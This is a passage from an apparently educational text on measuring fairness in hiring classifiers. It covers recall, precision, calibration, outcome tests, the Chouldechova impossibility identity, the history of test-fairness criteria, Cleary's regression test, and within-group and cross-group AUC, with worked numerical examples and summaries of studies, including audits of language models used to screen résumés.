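The argument about incentives applies to hiring too, though these percentages don't, since they depend on the economics of lending. With a single threshold, an employer has little reason to learn how to assess a small group better, because the harm from poor predictions falls on the group's qualified members. With equal recall, the employer has to conduct more wasted interviews, 60 in this example, and can save money by finding a better test. The incentive is still weak for a very small group, because the cost is proportional to the group's size. Equalized odds creates a stronger incentive, since poor predictions for even a small group then limit how well the employer may classify everyone else.

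### Why US employers can't simply do this

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids this repair for race and sex. Section 703(l) bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cutoff scores, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added the ban in 1991, largely in response to public employment offices that had reported aptitude-test results as percentiles within each racial group. An employer might argue that a classifier's score isn't a "test", but a threshold of 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women is almost exactly what the section describes. The section doesn't mention age or disability, which other statutes cover.

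Title VII also allows disparate-impact claims, so an employer can be liable for using a classifier with unequal results and also for correcting them in the most direct way.

The employer can also narrow the gap by lowering the threshold for everyone. If a threshold of 0.4 gave a recall of 92% in group A and 80% in group B, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 12, but the employer would have to interview many more applicants. The developer can also collect features that predict better for group B, which Hardt and colleagues recommend trying before adjusting thresholds. Or it can train several models and choose one with a smaller recall gap when the same threshold is used for both groups. The law is less settled on how far a developer may let race or sex guide that choice, particularly since the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026.

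### Bias in Bios: recall and the gender balance of occupations

The recall gap became a standard measure in research on recruiting well before recruiters had chatbots. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English-language biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each biography opened with a sentence like "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers removed that sentence, kept the occupation as the label, and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest of the text. The 28 occupations ranged in size from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns.

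They tried three kinds of classifier. One used only which words appeared, another averaged numerical representations of the words, and the third was a neural network that read the words in order. They ran each on the full text and again after deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". They held back a quarter of the biographies for testing and used them to calculate recall for women minus recall for men in each occupation.

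Recall tended to be lower for whichever gender was the minority in an occupation. The correlation between the recall gap between women and men and an occupation's share of women was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three classifiers on the full text.

When the smaller group has lower recall, it makes up a smaller share of the people a classifier finds than of the qualified people. In the test data, 14.6% of surgeons were women. The simplest classifier recognised 71% of the men and 54.5% of the women. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would find about 606 of the 854 men and 80 of the 146 women, so women would make up 11.6% of the surgeons it found. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which the people found in one round became the candidates for the next, and the minority's share kept shrinking.

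Gendered words caused part of the recall gaps. When the researchers removed first names and swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he", the predicted occupation changed for between 4.6% and 12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier. Deleting these words narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same. But the gaps didn't close, and their correlation with the occupations' gender balance was still between 0.71 and 0.74. The remaining words also carry information about gender. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, a classifier could still guess gender correctly from the edited text about two times in three.

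The label in this study is unusually clean because it records the job stated in the biography, not how well the person does it. The study therefore measures whether a recruiter searching for surgeons would find the women who are surgeons, which is closer to sourcing candidates than to screening them. The classifiers are also simple by today's standards, so the sizes of the gaps describe older systems.

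### Recall in recent résumé audits

Most audits of large language models compare résumés that differ only in the name or another sign of group membership. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports how often 13 models accepted matched male and female profiles. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the other twelve favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap. In *Bias in Bios*, by contrast, the direction of the gap depended on the occupation.

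These are gaps in selection rate, since nobody labelled the profiles as qualified or unqualified. They are related to recall, though. Matched profiles give both groups the same base rate, so

**gap in selection rate = base rate × recall gap + (1 − base rate) × gap in false positive rate**

A gap of 5.80 points could come from rejecting qualified men, recommending unqualified women, or both. These two errors would affect applicants very differently.

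To measure recall, an auditor needs résumés whose quality is known in advance. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) built such résumés from 186 real job adverts. Language models wrote a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications, then a weaker version with some of those removed and a stronger version with some of the advert's preferred qualifications added. Each tested model was given two résumés and could choose one or decline to choose. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs. Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones.

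Castleman and colleagues pair candidates from different groups, count how often the stronger candidate fails to win, and compare the results for each group. If a stronger Black candidate loses to a weaker white one more often than the reverse, the model makes more of the errors that harm qualified Black applicants. This resembles a recall gap, except that the model compares each candidate with one other person instead of a threshold. The models also often chose between equally qualified candidates when they should have declined to. In some occupations, such as software engineering, some models favored Black and female candidates.

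For an employer who wants a shortlist of *k* people, *recall at k* is the share of a group's qualified applicants who rank in the top *k*. It can't reach 100% if there are more qualified applicants than places. With 50 qualified applicants and a shortlist of 15, the maximum is 30%. Averaging how far each person moves in the ranking is less useful because, as *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) points out, most of the movement happens far down the list, where it hardly matters.

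In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) measured recall at 15. Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They had language models write 100 résumés for each of five jobs, with no signs of identity and a mix of suitable and unsuitable candidates. The models then rewrote each résumé nine times with different combinations of gender, age, distance from work, languages and disability. A ranking model of a type common in recruitment software scored all the résumés.

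Recall at 15 was 84% for the neutral résumés and between 82% and 88% for the nine rewritten variants. The largest gap was 4 points, in favor of the rewritten résumés. The difference in false positive rates never exceeded 0.44 points.

The test was too weak to offer much reassurance. The published rates are consistent with a total of 50 suitable candidates across the five jobs, which would make the largest gap two people. Yashwant and colleagues used a fixed rule, not a recruiter's judgment, to determine who counted as suitable. More seriously, they ranked each variant separately, so résumés with a woman's name, for example, competed only with others rewritten in the same way. If the model had taken the same number of points off every résumé in a variant, their order would not have changed and there would have been no recall gap. Average scores rose slightly for all nine variants, which suggests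 that the model did not do this, but the recall figures alone couldn't have ruled it out.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring 41 equally qualified versions of a résumé for each job and recording how often each group's version gets the highest score of the 41. All of them should tie, so a group whose version gets the top score less often is losing qualified candidates from a very selective shortlist.

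Recall figures for real applicants are harder to find. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) developed a monitoring system with InfoJobs, a European job platform with over 10 million candidates. Applicants give their sensitive data to an independent third party after they learn the result of their application, and encryption lets the platform compare groups without seeing individual answers. This provides the missing group data, but to measure equal opportunity the platform also needs a clear rule for who counts as qualified, which raises the problem of biased and missing labels.

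### Objections to relying on recall

Recall does not measure how the classifier treats unqualified applicants. Suppose Model 1 kept its threshold for group A but recommended 80% of group B at random. Recall would be 80% in both groups, and equal opportunity would hold, although 320 of the 400 people recommended from group B would be unqualified. Yashwant and colleagues note that a developer can easily pass an audit that checks only for wrongful rejections by inflating the scores of everyone in a group, so they include unsuitable candidates too. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a case of unequal treatment among unqualified applicants, in which one version of ChatGPT rated an underqualified résumé higher than the nameless original only when the résumé had a name associated with Black people.

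Equalized odds detects both cases, but enforcing it can make the classifier worse for one group, as the lottery in group A did. A sensible compromise is to report false positive rates beside recall and investigate large differences without forcing the rates to match. An auditor who has the labels to calculate recall needs nothing more to calculate the false positive rate.

Another objection is that equal recall can still leave one group with a low selection rate. If Model 1 had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, it would satisfy equalized odds but select 44% of group A and 32% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.73. A better classifier would lower the ratio further, and a perfect one would bring it to 0.50. Defenders of equal opportunity reply that this is intended, because the remaining difference comes from the share of qualified applicants in each group, not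 from the classifier's mistakes.

That reply works only if the base rates are fair. With equal recall, women would have remained 14.6% of the surgeons the classifier correctly identified in *Bias in Bios*. This would have stopped the classifier from making the imbalance worse, but it would not have addressed why so few surgeons were women. That is a good argument for keeping the impact ratio in the audit alongside recall.

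The recall gap also depends on the threshold. Suppose Model 1 gives these results:

| Threshold | Recall, A | Recall, B | Gap | B's recall divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 92% | 80% | 12 points | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2% | 8 points | 0.20 |

The recall gap is smallest at a threshold of 0.9, but a qualified applicant from group B is only a fifth as likely to advance there as one from group A. Group B's recall at that threshold rests on two people, so sampling error is a serious concern. Gaps in percentage points shrink when recall is low for every group, so an auditor of a very selective employer should report the ratio as well. A lenient threshold can also hide differences between groups. When *Beyond the Name* (2026) asked language models for a yes or no on each candidate, most of the models advanced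 everyone, which left no difference to measure.

The remedy is to calculate recall at the threshold or shortlist length the employer uses, and at a few nearby values in case it changes. A classifier satisfies equal opportunity at every threshold only if the scores of qualified applicants have the same distribution in each group.

Even a large recall gap, measured at the right threshold, doesn't show what caused it. Hardt and colleagues prove this about their own measures with two invented cases. In one, the score relies partly on a marker of group membership, such as the language someone speaks at home. In the other, it relies only on something like income, which differs between groups but directly affects whether people repay a loan. Labels, groups and scores are statistically identical in the two cases, so any test that uses only those three things must give the same result for both, although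 most people would judge the cases differently.

Legal liability depends on how a disparity arises as well as on whether one exists, according to *PopResume* (2026). It proposes an audit that separates disparities due to job-relevant qualifications from those due to proxies for group membership. To make that separation, an auditor has to examine the features and make assumptions about what causes what. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a recall gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination.

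## Precision gaps and what a recommendation means in each group

Precision is the share of recommended applicants who are qualified. A recruiter with a list of recommended applicants is more likely to care about precision than recall, which matters most to qualified applicants who fear rejection. Model 1's precision is 73% in group A and 60% in group B, so its recommendation is weaker evidence that an applicant is qualified when the applicant is from group B.

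### Predictive parity and calibration

A classifier satisfies *predictive parity* if its precision is the same in each group:

P(qualified | recommended, group A) = P(qualified | recommended, group B)

*Calibration* is a similar condition on the scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the predicted outcome, whatever their group. In hiring, this means that for every score *s*:

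P(qualified | score = *s*, group A) = P(qualified | score = *s*, group B)

Many researchers also require the score to equal that probability, so that 70% of applicants who score 0.7 are qualified.

Low precision wastes employers' interviews. If recruiters notice that recommended applicants from group B disappoint them more often, they may start to discount every recommendation from that group, including the correct ones. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts warn in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (2008) that extra false positives in a minority group can seem to justify prejudice against it. Precision is also easier to estimate than recall, because the employer only needs to learn how the recommended applicants turned out.

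A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose a classifier recommends everyone who scores above 0.5, and the recommended applicants have only two different scores:

| Score | Group A: recommended | Group A: qualified | Group B: recommended | Group B: qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 80 | 48 |
| **Total** | **200** | **150 (75%)** | **100** | **66 (66%)** |

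In both groups, applicants who score 0.9 have a 90% chance of being qualified, and those who score 0.6 have a 60% chance. Precision is higher in group A because a larger share of its recommended applicants score 0.9.

Calibration also doesn't prevent very poor treatment of a group. In Model 1's applicant pool, 20% of group B is qualified. If a developer gave every applicant in group B a score of 0.2, the scores would be perfectly calibrated for that group. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would reject all 100 of the group's qualified applicants.

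### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed detecting discrimination by comparing success rates between groups, a method called an *outcome test*. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers do, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally safe minority applicants. In hiring, if the women an employer recommends perform better than the men, the employer may have held the women to a higher standard.

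An auditor applying the outcome test to Model 1 would suspect that group A faces the higher bar, because recommended applicants from group A are more often qualified. Yet Model 1 rejects qualified applicants from group B twice as often as those from group A. The same precision gap can therefore be seen as worse service to group B, whose recommendations are less reliable, or as leniency towards it.

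The outcome test can also give the wrong answer about whether two groups faced the same threshold. In the table above, everyone faced a threshold of 0.5, but 75% of the recommended applicants in group A were qualified and only 66% in group B. An auditor using the test would wrongly conclude that group A faced a higher threshold. A small change in the threshold affects only the applicants close to it, whereas precision averages over everyone above it, including people who would have passed at almost any threshold. Researchers call this problem *infra-marginality*.

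Infra-marginality can also hide a real double standard. Suppose group B instead had 80 applicants with a 75% chance of being qualified and 100 with a 60% chance, and the employer recommended only the first 80. Precision would be 75% in both groups. But the employer would have rejected 100 people from group B who were as likely to be qualified as 100 people it recommended from group A.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows that the same figures can result from discrimination against either group. In its invented example, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% and 44% of those they search. The lower find rate for red drivers suggests that police search them on weaker suspicion. That would be true if police searched red drivers with at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband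 and blue drivers with at least a 35% chance, which could produce these figures. But if blue drivers' chances were more spread out, the same figures could arise with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would discriminate against blue drivers.

The outcome test is more reliable when combined with a comparison of selection rates. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove that a group with a lower selection rate and a higher success rate among those selected is held to a higher standard, provided one condition holds. Roughly, among people with the same estimated chance of success, the group's share must either only rise or only fall as that chance increases. They found this approximately true in data on lending, law school, criminal defendants and police stops. Under Model 1, group B has a lower selection rate but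 also a lower success rate, so the combined test is inconclusive.

The condition is most doubtful when success is easier to predict in one group than in the other. In Gaebler and Goel's example, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of the first group and 38% of the second, whose chances of repaying are more spread out. Among borrowers, 62% of the first group and 67% of the second repay. The combined test would wrongly find discrimination against the second group. This is a concern in hiring, where auditors often suspect that a classifier predicts better for some groups than for others.

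Outcome tests are most useful for human decisions, because nobody can look up a recruiter's threshold. A classifier's threshold is usually known, so an auditor can check whether applicants who score near it are equally likely to be qualified in each group. In the last section's example, 20 of the 80 group B applicants who scored between 0.4 and 0.5 were qualified, or 25%. If 40% of group A's applicants in that band were qualified, Model 1 would be rejecting stronger applicants from group A than from group B, at least near the threshold. The band needs to be narrow, because the two groups' scores can be distributed differently within a wide band, which is the infra-marginality problem again. But a narrow band may contain very few people.

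### Why precision, recall and the false positive rate can't all match

An identity from Chouldechova shows why a classifier generally cannot have both equal precision and equalized odds when base rates differ between groups.

As in the derivation for accuracy, a group of *N* applicants has base rate × recall × *N* true positives. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), so the number of false positives is

FP = TP × (1 − precision) / precision

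The false positive rate is FP divided by the number of unqualified applicants, which is (1 − base rate) × *N*. Substituting for FP and TP cancels *N*:

**false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall**

For Model 1, the identity gives the false positive rates already counted:

- Group A: (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.273 / 0.727) × 0.8 = 20%
- Group B: (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.6 = 10%

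If a developer improves Model 1 until group B has the same precision (72.7%) and recall (80%) as group A, the false positive rate in group B must be 0.25 × 0.375 × 0.8 = 7.5%, against 20% in group A. If the developer instead matches group A's recall and false positive rate, precision in group B is 50%.

| | Group A | Group B, with A's precision and recall | Group B, with A's recall and false positive rate |
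|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 320 | 80 | 80 |
| False positives | 120 | 30 | 80 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 7.5% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 44% | 22% | 32% |

Group B can't match group A on both precision and the false positive rate. Even if the classifier found every qualified applicant in group B, matching group A's precision of 72.7% would require a false positive rate of at most 9.4%, which is lower than group A's.

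The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the classifier never recommends an unqualified person, because precision is then 100% and the false positive rate is 0% in both groups. (There is a trivial exception too, for a classifier that recommends no qualified applicants.)

Chouldechova derived the identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct, and the groups had different base rates: 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. With equal precision and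 equal recall, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a version for whole scores. When base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can meet at most one of three requirements: that it has the same distribution in both groups, that it has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label, and that each value of the score means the same in both groups.

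### What the impossibility result does and doesn't imply

The result doesn't justify the gaps in Model 1, whose precision, recall and false positive rate all differ between groups. A developer can equalize recall and precision across groups at the same time, so a vendor who says that perfect fairness is impossible hasn't answered a complaint about the recall gap.

Equal precision and recall may be the most attractive combination for job screening. An unqualified applicant from group B would still be less likely to get a recommendation by mistake, but most people would mind that less than a wrongful rejection. The developer can't reach this combination by moving a threshold. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.4 in the last section raised recall to 80% but cut precision to 44%. The developer needs information that predicts better for group B. Even then, group B's selection rate would be half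 of group A's, because when precision and recall are equal, the impact ratio always equals the ratio of the base rates.

The gaps that the identity requires can also be small. If group B's base rate were 38% instead of 20%, matching group A's precision and recall would give it a false positive rate of 18.4%, only 1.6 points below group A's. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a study of 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small differences and found many models that nearly satisfied the conflicting metrics. So an auditor should calculate how large a gap the base rates require before accepting that an observed gap was unavoidable.

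The identity takes the base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, point out that people may change their behavior in response to how an institution classifies them. They design a system that first equalizes error rates and then adjusts the rewards or penalties in each group until people in both groups behave alike. Base rates are then equal and the conflict disappears, but the same decision may have different consequences for each group. An employer could hardly do this openly for race or sex, since Title VII also bans discrimination in pay. Training or outreach can also change base rates and is more practical for hiring, although it takes longer than adjusting a classifier.

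Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that a classifier can pass any finite list of fairness tests and still fail another. Their proof treats any difference between the groups' data as a violation of some criterion, and many such differences, like a different average commuting distance, may not be unfair. The result is still a good reason not to call a classifier "certified fair" after it passes four or five tests.

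### The test-fairness debate of the 1960s and 1970s

Psychologists had much of this argument decades earlier about written tests. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces it to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to question whether hiring and college admission tests discriminated.

In 1968, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service defined a test as biased against or in favor of a group if its predictions of that group's later performance are consistently too low or too high. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias against Black students.

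Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could meet this definition and still select too few people from the lower-scoring group. He proposed that the number of people selected should be proportional to the number who could succeed, so that (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) is equal across groups. Model 1 comes fairly close, with 440 / 400 = 1.10 in group A and 100 / 100 = 1.00 in group B. This shows a weakness of Thorndike's rule, which depends on how many people the employer selects but not on whether those people could succeed.

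Nancy Cole fixed this in 1973 by requiring equal recall, a criterion researchers rediscovered in 2016 as equal opportunity. Also in 1973, Robert Linn described equal precision as a possible criterion but didn't recommend it. Richard Darlington had already proved in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the groups perform equally well.

Cole's *Bias in Selection* shows how much the choice matters. In one of Cole's invented cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places, and 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants could succeed. Test scores relate to later performance in the same way in both groups, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition.

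| Selection rule | Minority selected | Majority selected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike's rule | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal recall | 16.4% | 20.9% |

Selecting the people with the highest predicted performance gives an impact ratio of 0.19. Employers have an obvious reason to prefer this rule, since it aims for the best performers, but if scores predict poorly for a group, few of its members can earn a high prediction. In another of Cole's cases, the rule selects none of the minority applicants, although 15.9% of them could succeed. Equal recall lowers the success rate among the people selected only modestly in these examples, from 81% to 75% in that case.

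According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on these criteria almost stopped after 1976, partly because nobody could say when one definition should take priority over another. Several participants in the debate had come to think that the choice depended on values, which statistics couldn't settle.

### Cleary's regression test

Cleary's definition nevertheless became the standard one in personnel psychology. It resembles calibration, but it usually applies to an outcome with many levels, such as a performance rating. To test for it, a researcher fits a line predicting performance from the score for everyone together, then fits a second model that allows the groups to differ:

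performance = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × score + *b*₂ × group + *b*₃ × (score × group)

Here *group* is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. If the second model predicts performance significantly better than the first, the researcher concludes that the test has *predictive bias*. If *b*₃ isn't zero, the slopes differ, so an extra point on the test predicts a larger increase in performance in one group than in the other. If *b*₃ is zero and *b*₂ isn't, the two groups' regression lines are parallel but one is higher.

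Suppose the lines are 2.0 + 0.3 × score for group A and 1.7 + 0.3 × score for group B. Employees who scored 6 would have an average rating of 3.8 in group A and 3.5 in group B. A single line for everyone would fall between the two, so its predicted ratings would be too low for group A and too high for group B.

When researchers find any bias in employment tests, it is usually this kind of overprediction for minority groups. Many psychologists have concluded that the tests, if anything, favor minorities. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010) dispute this in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*. Their simulations suggest that statistical problems, such as unreliable measurements, could produce the apparent overprediction.

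They also argue that most studies are far too small to detect a difference in slopes. They calculated that one reanalysis, which covered 17,020 white and 1,212 Black employees, had only about a 10% chance of detecting one. That figure holds only if the true difference is about as small as the observed one, so the study may still have been able to detect a large difference. But reviews of validation studies, which check whether tests predict job performance, report median samples of roughly 70 to 110 people. An employer can learn very little from a finding of "no significant bias" in a sample that small.

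### Does limiting adverse impact create predictive bias?

Developers can train a classifier to predict performance while keeping the impact ratio above a set minimum. *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports three investigations of such methods. Study 1 argues that limiting adverse impact almost always creates predictive bias in Cleary's sense, even when none of the features has that bias.

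The developer in Study 1 may use race during training, but the finished classifier can't use it. The developer wants to fill a fixed number of places with the people who have the highest expected performance. Without a limit on adverse impact, the best score for an applicant with features *x* is E(performance | *x*), the average performance of people with those features.

The limit in effect requires the classifier to select at least a certain number of minority applicants. Since the classifier can't see who they are, it can only add up each selected applicant's probability of belonging to the minority. The developer therefore has to maximise total expected performance while keeping the total of these probabilities high enough. The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, puts a price λ on the requirement and gives each applicant the score

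**E(performance | *x*) + λ × P(minority | *x*)**

If the classifier would have met the limit anyway, λ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise λ is positive, and applicants get a bonus for having features typical of the minority. Minority applicants get a larger bonus on average, unless the features reveal nothing about group membership. The bonus raises their scores but not their performance, so their scores tend to overpredict how well they will do.

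The bonus can also hurt some minority applicants. Suppose λ is 1 point on a five-point performance scale. One minority applicant has an expected rating of 4.0, but a career typical of the majority, so the classifier estimates only a 10% chance that they belong to the minority. They score 4.0 + 0.1 = 4.1. Another applicant has an expected rating of 3.7 and an estimated 60% chance of being in the minority, and scores 3.7 + 0.6 = 4.3. The second applicant now ranks higher, even if they belong to the majority. If strong performers are more common in the majority, the minority applicants who lose out this way will often be among the most qualified.

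Zhang and colleagues tested this in 4,320 runs that simulated scores on five common selection measures, including cognitive ability and a structured interview. They found statistically significant predictive bias in 89.6% of runs. Most of it was a difference in intercepts, and on average the scores overpredicted Black applicants' performance. In one set of simulations, requiring an impact ratio of at least 0.7 led the classifier to reject more than 20% of the minority applicants whom an unconstrained classifier would have selected. They also found predictive bias in test results from a large company, where the two groups' performance differed only slightly.

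Adding race to the model increased the explained variation in performance by only 2.6 percentage points on average, so bias was common but often modest. A tighter limit increases the total number of minority applicants selected, even though some individuals lose their places.

The proof also assumes an ideal classifier. The model must be flexible enough to learn the true relationship between features and performance, and the training data must be plentiful and come from the same population as the applicants. Because the bias remains even under these assumptions, better modelling can't remove it. But the assumptions also mean that the developer starts with the most accurate score possible from the available features, so any reduction in adverse impact lowers expected performance. Real classifiers are less accurate than this ideal. A developer may find another model that is about as accurate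 and has a smaller disparity, as Raghavan and Kim note, or collect a new feature that helps to identify good minority applicants.

### Should Cleary's criterion be the standard?

Some psychologists reject the idea that predictive bias in Cleary's sense makes a test unfair. In *Not Seeing Clearly With Cleary*, Meade and Tonidandel (2010) argue that their profession relies too heavily on Cleary's test, and that removing differences in prediction is sometimes impossible or undesirable.

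Borsboom and colleagues prefer to start from *measurement invariance*, which means that people of equal ability have the same distribution of test scores across groups. Roger Millsap proved that, except in unusual cases, a test can't be both measurement invariant and free of predictive bias when the groups differ in ability. An employer who insists on Cleary's criterion may therefore need a test that gives equally able people from different groups different average scores.

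Suppose ability has only two levels, qualified and unqualified, and a classifier recommends 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in each group. With Model 1's base rates, the identity in this section implies that 73% of recommended applicants are qualified in group A, but only 50% in group B. A researcher would find that a recommendation overpredicts group B's performance, even though equally able people had the same chance of being recommended.

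When ability varies continuously, recall can differ too. In the group with lower average ability, a larger share of the qualified people are just above the line, where an imperfect test is most likely to miss them. Borsboom and colleagues therefore don't offer measurement invariance as a complete definition of fair selection. They suggest giving extra questions to people who score near the cutoff, which would reduce these differences in error rates without treating the groups differently.

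They also point out that the direction of the regression matters. A researcher who predicts performance from test scores may find that the test favors the minority. A researcher who uses the same data to predict test scores from performance may find that minority employees score lower than equally good majority employees, which looks like bias against the minority. Both patterns can hold at once, just as group B can have both lower precision and lower recall under Model 1.

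This objection weakens the conclusion that a limit on adverse impact is unfair because it creates predictive bias. If the original test overpredicted minority performance only because it measured ability imperfectly, more overprediction doesn't by itself show that the new classifier treats equally able people worse. But the objection doesn't affect the finding about rejected minority applicants, because Zhang and colleagues identified them by comparing two sets of selections, not by using Cleary's test. An employer that limits adverse impact should make the same comparison and examine the minority applicants who lose their places. Whether they really were the stronger candidates depends on the performance ratings behind the predictions, which may be biased.

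## AUC gaps and how well applicants are ranked

Recall and precision both change with the threshold, and a vendor that sells only scores may not know which threshold each client will use. Such a vendor needs a measure of the ranking itself, usually the AUC, which is how often a qualified applicant outranks an unqualified one.

### Counting pairs

Suppose eight people from group A apply for a job. The four qualified applicants score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four unqualified ones score 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

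There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to pair a qualified applicant with an unqualified one. The qualified applicants who scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each outrank all four unqualified applicants, while the one who scored 0.4 outranks only two. That makes 14 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUC is 14/16 = 0.875. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

The AUC counts a tied pair as half a correctly ranked pair. If an auditor has only yes-or-no recommendations, many pairs tie and the AUC equals the balanced accuracy, which for Model 1 was 0.80 in group A and 0.75 in group B.

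AUC is the area under the ROC (*receiver operating characteristic*) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. With a threshold above 0.9, the classifier recommends nobody and both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, the curve rises by 0.25 at the score of each of the four qualified applicants and moves right by 0.25 at the score of each unqualified one. For group A, it goes up three steps, right two, up one and right two. The area underneath is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875, the same as the pair count. The two methods agree because each step to the right represents one unqualified applicant, and the height of the curve there is the share of qualified applicants who outrank that person.

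To compare groups, an auditor computes each group's AUC from pairs within that group and subtracts one AUC from the other. Both people in a pair should have applied for the same vacancy, since applicants for different jobs never competed. Every pair contains one qualified and one unqualified person, so the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. If group A had ten times as many unqualified applicants with the same distribution of scores, its AUC would still be 0.875. This is an advantage over accuracy and precision when base rates differ.

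### Equal AUCs with unequal recall

Now suppose eight people from group B apply for the same job, and each scores 0.15 lower than their counterpart in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of qualified applicants | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.25 |
| Scores of unqualified applicants | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Recall at a threshold of 0.68 | 75% | 25% |

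Subtracting the same amount from every score in group B leaves the order within the group unchanged, so its ROC curve and AUC stay the same. But with a threshold of 0.68, the classifier recommends three of the four qualified applicants in group A and only one of the four in group B. This could happen if the classifier had learned to lower scores for a feature that nearly everyone in group B shares. The ManpowerGroup test of rewritten résumés had the same weakness.

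An AUC gap can also exist without changing who is recommended. If the lowest-scoring qualified applicant in group A scored 0.1 instead of 0.4, the group's AUC would fall to 12/16 = 0.75, but a threshold of 0.68 would still select the same three people. An AUC gap is therefore good evidence that the scores are less informative for one group, and a reason to look for better features, but it is poor evidence about who gets turned away.

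### Cross-group AUC

The missing comparison is between people in different groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, define a *cross-group AUC*, which they call xAUC:

xAUC(A, B) = P(a qualified applicant from A scores higher than an unqualified applicant from B)

xAUC(B, A) reverses the groups. In the example, group B's qualified applicants win 12 of their 16 comparisons with group A's unqualified applicants, and group A's qualified applicants win 15 of 16 against group B's.

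| | Against unqualified A | Against unqualified B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants from A | 14/16 = 0.875 | 15/16 = 0.94 |
| Qualified applicants from B | 12/16 = 0.75 | 14/16 = 0.875 |

The two cross-group values differ by 19 points, although the AUC gap between the groups is zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that the overall AUC is a weighted average of the two within-group AUCs and the two cross-group values. The weights depend on each group's share of the qualified and of the unqualified applicants. Here the weights are equal, so the overall AUC is 55/64, or about 0.86. A vendor could truthfully report an AUC of 0.86 overall and 0.875 in each group without disclosing the cross-group gap.

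Applicants usually compete with everyone in the pool, so it may be more natural to compare each group's qualified applicants with all the unqualified ones. In the example, group A's qualified applicants rank higher in 29 of 32 comparisons (91%), and group B's in 26 of 32 (81%). Kallus and Zhou call this share a *balanced* xAUC.

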